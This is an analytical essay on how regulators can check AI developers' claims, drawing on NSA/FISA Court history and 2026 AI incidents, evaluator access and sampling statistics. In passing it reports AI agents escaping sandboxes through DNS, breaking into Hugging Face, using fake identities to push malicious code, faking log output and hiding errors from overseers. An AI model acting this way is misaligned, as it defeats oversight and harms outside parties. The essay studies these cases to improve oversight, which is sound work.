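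The meaning of "monitored" can change as monitoring expands. OpenAI first focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its frontier reinforcement learning runs. By August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), its main monitoring rule covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as a model called Sol used tools. It also covered any other tool use by a newer model, Astra. "We monitor our models" could describe either arrangement. A useful definition states which models and activities are covered, what the monitor reads, and how soon someone must act. OpenAI, for example, aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a likely serious breach was a false alarm.

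"Trained on" can mean that a model learned to reproduce a text, or only that the text could affect the model's reward. Graders at Anthropic and OpenAI received chain-of-thought text by mistake, so that text could affect the reward. Someone who took "trained on" to mean learning to reproduce a text could still have said honestly that the company did not train on the chain of thought.

One way to test a definition is to ask an engineer and a lawyer separately whether it covers the same borderline case. This would not have been enough at the NSA, because its offices all read "archived data" the same way, so someone from the regulator has to answer too.

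Developers can agree on a term but measure it differently. OpenAI's leaders want to set limits on AI capability based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

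### An engineer's name on each statement

A developer could have a named engineer sign every technical statement it gives a regulator. Before signing, the engineer would have to examine the component and record which version they checked, how and when. A lawyer would sign separately to confirm that the statement answers the regulator's question. The two signatures are meant to prevent the failure behind the alert list, where the lawyer who wrote the description and the engineers' reviewer each relied on the other.

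A signature alone does little to make an account accurate. Officials swore to false descriptions for years, and even Alexander's declaration of February 2009 contained small, harmless errors. In June the NSA found that the phone-records programme had produced 274 reports by February, not 275, and that his total of the phone numbers in them was also wrong. Signing helps because the signer has to list the checks, and an engineer who has made none will find the list hard to fill in.

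Developers have mostly asked senior people to approve decisions instead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The September guidelines go further. They would let each of several senior managers veto a training run, and would count safety in the performance reviews of the people leading the run. A veto is valuable, but a chief scientist has probably not looked at the settings of a particular test machine. The performance reviews could also discourage people from reporting incidents if a clean record earns a better rating.

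The guidelines also provide for written dissents, or "pre-mortems", in which people explain beforehand how a run could go wrong. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists these among the measures OpenAI proposed. A request for dissents in August 2006 might have prompted one of the NSA employees who knew about the unapproved numbers to offer a correction.

Engineers also need to be able to refuse to sign, and the regulator should learn when they do. OpenAI accepted something similar in a November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research, an outside organisation assessing its models. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

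### Proof that a fix works

Judge Walton of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court required an affidavit stating that any technological remedy had been "tested and demonstrated to be successful". One software change had already failed, and he doubted that safeguards built for one set of problems would work on others.

The NSA tested the barrier it installed in February 2009 by running manual searches and comparing the inputs with the outputs. It also examined the barrier's functions separately and together, and checked the logs. These tests were much better evidence of whether the barrier worked than an installation date, which is all the NSA would have had for the broken filter.

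The most convincing test usually recreates the situation in which the system originally failed. In July 2026, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, with new monitoring safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The result is more credible because OpenAI published the misses, but it rated their severity itself and tested only failures it already knew about.

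A fix can also stop working when another part of the system changes, so the developer should repeat the test after every relevant change. Doing so might have caught the fault that Anthropic's engineers exposed in 2025 by removing an old workaround.

### Notice when a description stops being true

The FISA Court's rules required the government to correct a material misstatement once it discovered one. A developer is more likely to discover its own misstatements if it keeps a register of everything it has told the regulator and links each statement to the parts of the map it depends on. When an engineer changes one of those parts, software alerts the person who signed the statement. That person rechecks the statement, and the company notifies the regulator if it is no longer true.

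This would help with errors that persist because nobody goes back to an old description. It also has to cover changes by suppliers. In January 2007, a phone company began sending the NSA records of calls between foreign numbers. During the 2009 review, the company asked whether the court's order applied to those records. The court excluded them from its order of 29 May 2009, and the company stopped sending them that day.

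A developer's notice also has to explain why the change matters. In August 2008 the government described to the court a tool that linked several phone numbers to the same user. It had also told the court that analysts used the linked numbers to start searches. But the court never addressed whether approval of one number covered the others, and the government didn't file a notice about this until June 2009. It would have done better to cite the suspicion rule and ask the court how it applied. Developers could easily overwhelm a regulator with notices, so the duty should cover only changes that make an earlier statement false or raise a new question about a rule, which would usually exclude routine software updates.

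### Records that nobody has to write

Automatic records let people check a developer's statement about its system against what actually ran. For a training run, the records might include the versions of the model and code, the data used, the text sent to each grader and every network connection. They help most when nobody has measured what a system does, because staff can count events afterwards without relying on memory.

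A log needs to record enough for an auditor to tell whether each action was allowed. The NSA database overlooked by the agency's compliance office logged every detail the court's order required: who searched it, from which computer, when and for what. But analysts often searched for a number one or two steps away from the approved one, and the log did not always show which approved number they had started from. In those cases, an auditor couldn't tell from the log whether the search was allowed. The NSA acted to add the missing detail in January 2009. The database had also crashed in September 2008, and the agency recovered only enough data for sample audits.

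OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would protect the transcripts from accidental edits and from agents trying to hide what they did, but it wouldn't ensure that the transcripts were complete.

Audrey Tang (2026) notes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that an outsider can't confirm that the model a company tested is the model people use, or that a published transcript is complete. Tang compares this with operating systems whose components each have a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. Signing a hash along with a test report would tie the report to one exact version of a model, but it would not show that the company tested that version properly.

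### "The model had no Internet access during evaluation"

An engineer could not safely sign this sentence as it stands. "The model" might mean one version or every copy running that week. "No access" might mean that the model could not connect, or only that nobody saw it connect. "The Internet" might include an internal service that downloads software from outside. "During evaluation" might leave out setup, repeat attempts or work at an outside firm.

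Once the company has settled these meanings, engineers have to trace every route out of the test machines. These include direct connections, shared services, other agents, stored passwords and the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses. DNS is easy to overlook because people think of it as a directory. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September 2026, a research model OpenAI was training exploited a gap in the company's DNS settings to gain limited Internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It had spent part of August strengthening its research environments and attacking them to find weaknesses.

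The engineers then try to reach a company-controlled outside server from each type of test machine and by each route. They should make the same attempts from a machine with normal access, to confirm that the tests would detect an open connection. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live Internet and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a sensible addition because capable models may find routes that the engineers haven't listed. A weaker model's failure to escape would be poor evidence that a stronger one would also fail.

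Finally, the company needs a log of outgoing connections from equipment that the model can't control, along with the network settings, the model's hash, the list of attempts and the test results. An engineer might then sign something like this invented statement:

> From 3 to 7 March, we ran 2,000 attempts with model version 12. The test machines could reach only one internal software service. We blocked outgoing connections, including DNS lookups, at the network boundary. We tried the 14 routes in the annex before the first attempt and after each change of settings, and none reached our outside server. The boundary log shows no outside connection from the test machines or the software service.

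The network engineer would sign for the blocking and the tests, and the person who ran the evaluation would sign for the list of attempts. If another firm supplied the machines, one of its engineers would sign too. Anthropic and Irregular would have had to discover their misunderstanding before anyone could sign. If the system had a service that downloads software from outside, the account's last sentence would be false. The engineers would have to rewrite it and check whether an agent could escape through that service, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

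The statement could still be wrong if there were a fifteenth route, so a regulator should also ask how quickly the company could stop an agent that got out. OpenAI says it can now stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

### Safety cases and what developers have adopted

A safety case combines such statements into "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. This is the British government institute's definition, which Anthropic used in sketches it published in 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have historically used such cases. For a training run, the main claim might be that it won't cause serious harm outside the company. The developer could support this claim by arguing that the model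 can't reach the Internet and that staff would stop it in time if it did. If the statement about Internet access turned out to be false, a reader could see which conclusions depended on it.

According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Anthropic similarly promised in its safety policy to make an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a risk report, in which a developer publishes the evidence behind its judgement and the gaps in that evidence.

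OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) went further, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Several of the guidelines address known failures. Staff and software would review training data, and graders would not see the chain of thought. Developers would use versions of the model saved partway through training to attack every service it could access during the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. But as The Indian Express notes, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. It isn't clear whether they would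 require documentation for an evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and it required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. It also said frontier training should take place without live Internet access. Mowshowitz's outline of the September guidelines includes public disclosure after incidents, but no duty to tell a regulator when an ordinary change makes an earlier statement false.

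Mowshowitz considers the guidelines a good list that would put developers far ahead of where they were. But he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of known risks. This is a strong criticism if the guidelines are used to argue that a system is safe, because a dangerous model might do something that nobody listed. It matters less for the accuracy of a developer's account. A list is often the right tool for that, since a company can check each of its graders even if it cannot foresee everything a model will do.

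### Speed and vague wording

Developers can object that training pipelines change too fast to document. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages, and nobody could rewrite that after every code change. Similarly, the NSA's counterterrorism engineers built some tools quickly, with little control over later changes, because the agency's needs kept changing. This saved time, but the agency later had to monitor or audit all of them.

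Most of the documentation doesn't have to be in prose. Software can record settings and versions, and a register can show which statements a change affects, so engineers would recheck a few statements instead of the whole case. This still takes time and money. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered, and that its stricter security significantly delayed research. The burden is a stronger objection for predictions about behaviour, which may need new experiments whenever training changes the model. But a company has no basis for repeating a statement of fact about its pipeline if it can't tell what has changed since it last made that statement.

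The other objection is that people who have to sign will choose vague words, and they probably will, particularly if a mistake could cost them their job. In February 2009 the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that its new safeguards "should prevent recurrences" and that it expected any problems found later to be historical. Walton emphasised "should" and "expects" when he quoted these assurances, and ordered the government to prove that the fixes worked.

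A regulator can do the same by requiring each statement to describe a test that could show it to be false. "We took reasonable steps to isolate the model" would not qualify, because no connection attempt could disprove it. The regulator should also accept "we don't know" as an answer, and treat a developer who promptly corrects an error much more leniently than one who failed to check. Otherwise an engineer who isn't sure whether a service can reach the Internet has a good reason to be vague.

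## How can a regulator check what a developer tells it?

Regulators can test a model themselves. In July 2026, British government testers found deceptive behaviour they had not expected this way. But even an excellent test of a finished model does not show how the developer trained it. To check a statement about training, a regulator needs records of the training runs and must choose for itself which records to read. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to show outside evaluators some of their internal records, largely on the companies' own terms.

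### The British tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models as agents, 122 times in all, to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. The agents were given tasks such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, some of which were against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

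In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

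AISI probably would not have found this by reading the developers' documents. It saw the behaviour because it had switched off their misuse filters and given the agents open internet access.

The discovery also depended partly on luck. AISI had not designed the test to detect deception and had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs. On 28 July, its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI's engineers therefore had a comprehension gap about their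 own test.

Agents took unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The 21 per cent rate for Mythos 5 isn't a reliable estimate of its usual rate, because the runs affected one another. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

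### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, and no run affects another. The chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour. With more than a few dozen runs, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

After 300 test runs with no misbehaviour, a regulator can put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on how often a model misbehaves, although a model that misbehaved at that rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the regulator would need about 30,000 clean runs. This matters because developers use models on a much larger scale than most regulators can test them. The OpenAI experiments that led to the Hugging Face break-in involved at least tens of thousands of agents. At that scale, misbehaviour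 that occurs once in a thousand runs would occur about ten times for every 10,000 agents.

The five models with clean results in AISI's exercise averaged fewer than nine runs each. With so few runs, the true rate of the behavior in any one of them could still be more than a quarter. The exercise is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but poor evidence that the others won't. If agents can leave messages for one another, even 300 runs may give a regulator much less information than 300 independent runs would.

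The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among three main limits of testing a model just before release. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse because it thinks its actions will have no real consequences. The latter apparently happened when Claude models attacked real companies during Anthropic's own tests. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed. More runs would not solve this problem, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others. Records of a model's ordinary work inside the company are better evidence, if the regulator can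 get them.

The regulator also has to know which version of a model it is testing, and with what settings. AISI's set-up was more permissive than any public product, so its results show what the models could do rather than what the public versions usually do. Testing only the product can make a model look safer than it is, as with OpenAI's research model. Testing the model in both the product and a more permissive set-up would cost more, but it would show the regulator how much of the safety depends on the software around the model.

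A test can also go out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in May, so an assessment that ended in March could not have found them.

### Checking one claim about training

A developer might tell a regulator that "the chain of thought was never used as a training signal". "Used" is vague, but the two could agree that the claim means no grader received the model's reasoning in any reinforcement learning that helped produce the model. Under that definition, the claim would have been false for several models at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

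The regulator could begin with the model's outputs, by setting tasks that tempt the model to cheat and reading its reasoning. If the reasoning contains no plan to cheat, the model may have had none, or training may have taught it to leave such plans out. If the reasoning does contain such plans, training probably hasn't put much pressure on it, but graders could still have seen a small share of it. OpenAI knew which of its models had been through the faulty training and still found no easily measurable effect, so a regulator with only the outputs would have learned almost nothing about whether the claim was true.

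Documents would show what the developer believed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an assessment that drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report. A regulator could learn from such material whether the developer had a rule about reasoning text, which models it covered, and whether anyone had checked that staff followed it. If nobody had checked, the regulator would have a good reason to look further. But if the company sincerely believed the claim, its documents would probably all support it, even if it were false.

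Staff sometimes know things that the documents leave out. If a regulator asked them whether the company trains on the chain of thought, they would probably repeat the official answer. The regulator would learn more by asking the engineer who built a particular grader what text it receives, and how the engineer knows. This kind of question might have revealed that the NSA's alert list contained unapproved numbers, since several people at the agency knew. It might not have worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, where nothing published suggests that anyone knew about the exposed reasoning and kept quiet. Staff there could have given honest but mistaken denials.

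The regulator's engineers could use the training code to trace how the software assembles the text for each grader. If they found a path by which the reasoning could reach a grader, they would have good reason to doubt the claim, though they would still need to establish that a training run had used that code. Finding no such path would not prove the claim, because the developer might have changed the code since the run, a team might have used its own version, or a setting stored elsewhere might determine what the grader receives.

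The strongest evidence is the text that graders received, and the regulator should draw the sample from the stored records itself. By the 3/*n* rule, if none of 3,000 randomly chosen records contained the reasoning, the regulator could say that graders had probably seen it in less than about 0.1 per cent of cases. One of the errors in training Claude Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01 per cent of samples, so a regulator would have needed to read about 30,000 records or more to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Anthropic's larger error affected only certain kinds of tasks, so the regulator should also sample each kind separately. To support a claim that graders never saw the reasoning, software would have to scan every record, as OpenAI's did.

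Even a full scan covers only the runs on the list, and a developer that prepares the list may forget a run or deliberately omit one. The regulator could compare the list with records the developer keeps for other reasons, such as the computing time recorded for each job. If the list matched those records and the scan found no exposure, the regulator could reasonably accept the claim for the recorded runs. If the scan found an exposure, the regulator would know that the claim was false but not how the exposure had changed the model.

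### What METR and Redwood could see at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much such a check depends on who selects the records. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee contracted to METR spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could do there.

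OpenAI had at first planned a two-day visit. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was a sensible way to find the attackers, but it could miss agents that had misbehaved in other ways. The investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back. It then gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these. They also had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

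Researchers with transcripts of agents using a message board tested whether the transcripts were complete by choosing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity in the period studied. Some transcripts had gaps, so the dataset probably captured a little over 90 per cent of that activity. A regulator could likewise check one set of records against another. The NSA's overseers could have compared the phone numbers on the alert list with the register of approvals.

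The investigators spoke to nine researchers and found them forthcoming. But they had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not take it from its systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. But the agents had tampered with some of the records, a risk the FISA Court did not face with the NSA's databases. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of a command. These fakes were small, obvious experiments, though METR cannot rule out better-hidden ones.

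OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. (Press coverage gave the period as 7 to 13 July, when nearly all the activity the investigators studied took place.) The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

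They therefore established a good deal about what the agents did but little about why OpenAI had such agents. METR has proposed that investigators also look for the training runs that reinforced the behaviour and check whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

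### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and has continuing access to its staff, systems and records. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September with a pledge of "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications in negotiations. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

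Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The known arrangements differ considerably:

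| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report | Narrow scope, and Anthropic must approve publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a separate test of its monitoring planned | One selected run, with access agreed in advance |
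| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers' controls | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved staff only |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Activity inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

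Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the external comprehension gap, the difference between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company understands. If the plan works perfectly, METR will share Anthropic's knowledge and possibly its mistakes. To find those mistakes, METR has to treat the company's beliefs as claims to test, and read the records behind them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising the work around specific claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove.

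Apollo's pilot comes close to what a regulator would need to check the claim about the chain of thought. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, with available reasoning and rewards. OpenAI can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo will find it hard to tell from outside why OpenAI withheld something, but it can explain publicly how the limits affected its conclusions.

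Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a similar safeguard. Transluce will publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will learn about at least some of the gaps in what Transluce saw, whereas the FISA Court's judges did not know which questions they had failed to ask. But Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and the six-week pilot was not due to start until early December. It hopes to do a fuller assessment in 2027.

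Staff interviews seem to be the weakest part of OpenAI's programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes both Von Arx's comments and OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

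Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. Some weeks before announcing the programme, OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. He and a colleague, Mikita Balesni, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with evaluators. The company disputed their account and said they had violated its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the firings could discourage colleagues from talking either way, and Balesni said some of them were afraid to speak.

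Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, and that seems right, judging by the published terms. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to the pledge. It is too early to judge any of these arrangements by their results. An outsider's presence alone would not have been enough at OpenAI in May, when the company's own staff saw the message board but did not grasp its importance. An outsider might have been more suspicious, but would have needed to be told about the alert or be free to search for it.

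### Auditors, engineers and technical panels

An auditor can check a company's claims without being based there. In financial audits, auditors choose which transactions to examine and write to the company's bank to confirm its balance. Both practices would suit AI. A regulator could ask a cloud provider how much computing time a developer bought, or ask Irregular, which supplied some of Anthropic's test environments, whether those environments were connected to the internet. METR made a similar check when it found that the date Hugging Face gave for cutting off the attackers matched the transcripts.

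But AI auditors have no settled standard to audit against, and the developer usually hires them. Anthropic has named Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, as an embedded evaluator and will fund its work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but a critical report could put its other business with Anthropic at risk, not just the evaluation fee. Having a regulator appoint the auditor and collect the fee from the developer would remove part of this conflict.

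A regulator with its own engineers can choose the auditor's questions, understand the answers, and do some of the work itself. AISI shows that a government can hire such people, but hiring enough will be hard when the companies they examine want the same skills and are seeking trillion-dollar valuations. Outside evaluators are also acquisition targets. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A regulator could manage with a small permanent team that knows which records to demand, and bring in specialists for particular jobs. It can't safely contract out the choice of records, because then nobody on its staff could tell whether the sample was any good.

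Technical panels need fewer people. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created a Technology Advisory Panel to advise ministers and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance. The panel advises on changes in technology and ways to make surveillance less intrusive, and it can do so without being asked. This is an advantage over the FISA Court's amici, who usually wait for a judge to notice that a case is novel.

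A standing panel can explain how a type of system usually works and ask what a vague term covers. It is less likely to discover that a particular system works differently from its description. In January 2023, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had unlawfully kept surveillance data for years, until 2019. The commissioner learned of this from MI5. The case is limited evidence against the panel, which existed for only the last part of that period. But it fits the American pattern of agencies finding their own violations first.

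### What deeper access costs

Developers worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The bar on working at two companies is reasonable, but having employees watch would make it harder for evaluators to interview a worried employee in private. In mid-October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews.

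Regulators can create security risks too. AISI had models with their filters switched off, and its AI agents attacked outsiders from a government research system. If regulators in several countries hold such models, each adds another place where an agent could escape or a thief could steal a model. AISI now plans tighter network controls and live monitoring, which a regulator should probably have before it asks for a dangerous model. For code and training records, it may be safer to send inspectors to the developer's offices, as METR did.

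When there is too much data to read by hand, a regulator may also come to depend on the developer's own model to analyse it. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them, using GPT-5.6 Sol and about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. METR reports that its analysis agents missed a large amount of data in one draft figure, and that one of them played down an attacker's deception. It noticed no deliberate lie but isn't confident that it would have. According to UA.News, OpenAI had reported that during training Sol left notes advising later versions to hide errors from users. A regulator could reduce the risk of relying on such a model by repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model and checking random passages by hand.

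Needing another invitation threatens an evaluator's independence more than receiving free credits does. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for the admission, and any evaluator without legal powers will feel the same pressure. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter asked for access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and suggested that the law should require it once an incident is serious enough. An investigator with that right would have less need to stay on good terms with the company.

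### Mistakes, lies and what neither explains

In-house engineers, auditors, embedded evaluators and technical panels can all help catch a developer's honest mistakes if they check its statements against other evidence. A panel could have asked what "archived data" meant, and an auditor could have read samples of what Anthropic's graders received. An honest developer has reason to welcome these checks because it wants to know when it is wrong.

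A dishonest developer will choose what the checker sees, so remedies for concealment work only if they take away that choice. A regulator can test a model's abilities itself, although the developer might supply a safer version than the one it uses. The regulator can also choose run records to inspect without notice, ask suppliers and customers for theirs, and interview staff without a manager present. Evaluators embedded on terms like METR's at Anthropic might detect concealment, but they would find it much harder if the developer chose which staff and runs they had access to. Courts can go further than these checks. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is unproven, but the lawsuit gives the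 state's lawyers a chance to demand internal records under a judge's supervision.

Reviewing the developer's own documents does little to expose a false belief or a lie if all of them contain it. A regulator also couldn't use any of these remedies to find out what a model learned from a known mistake in training.
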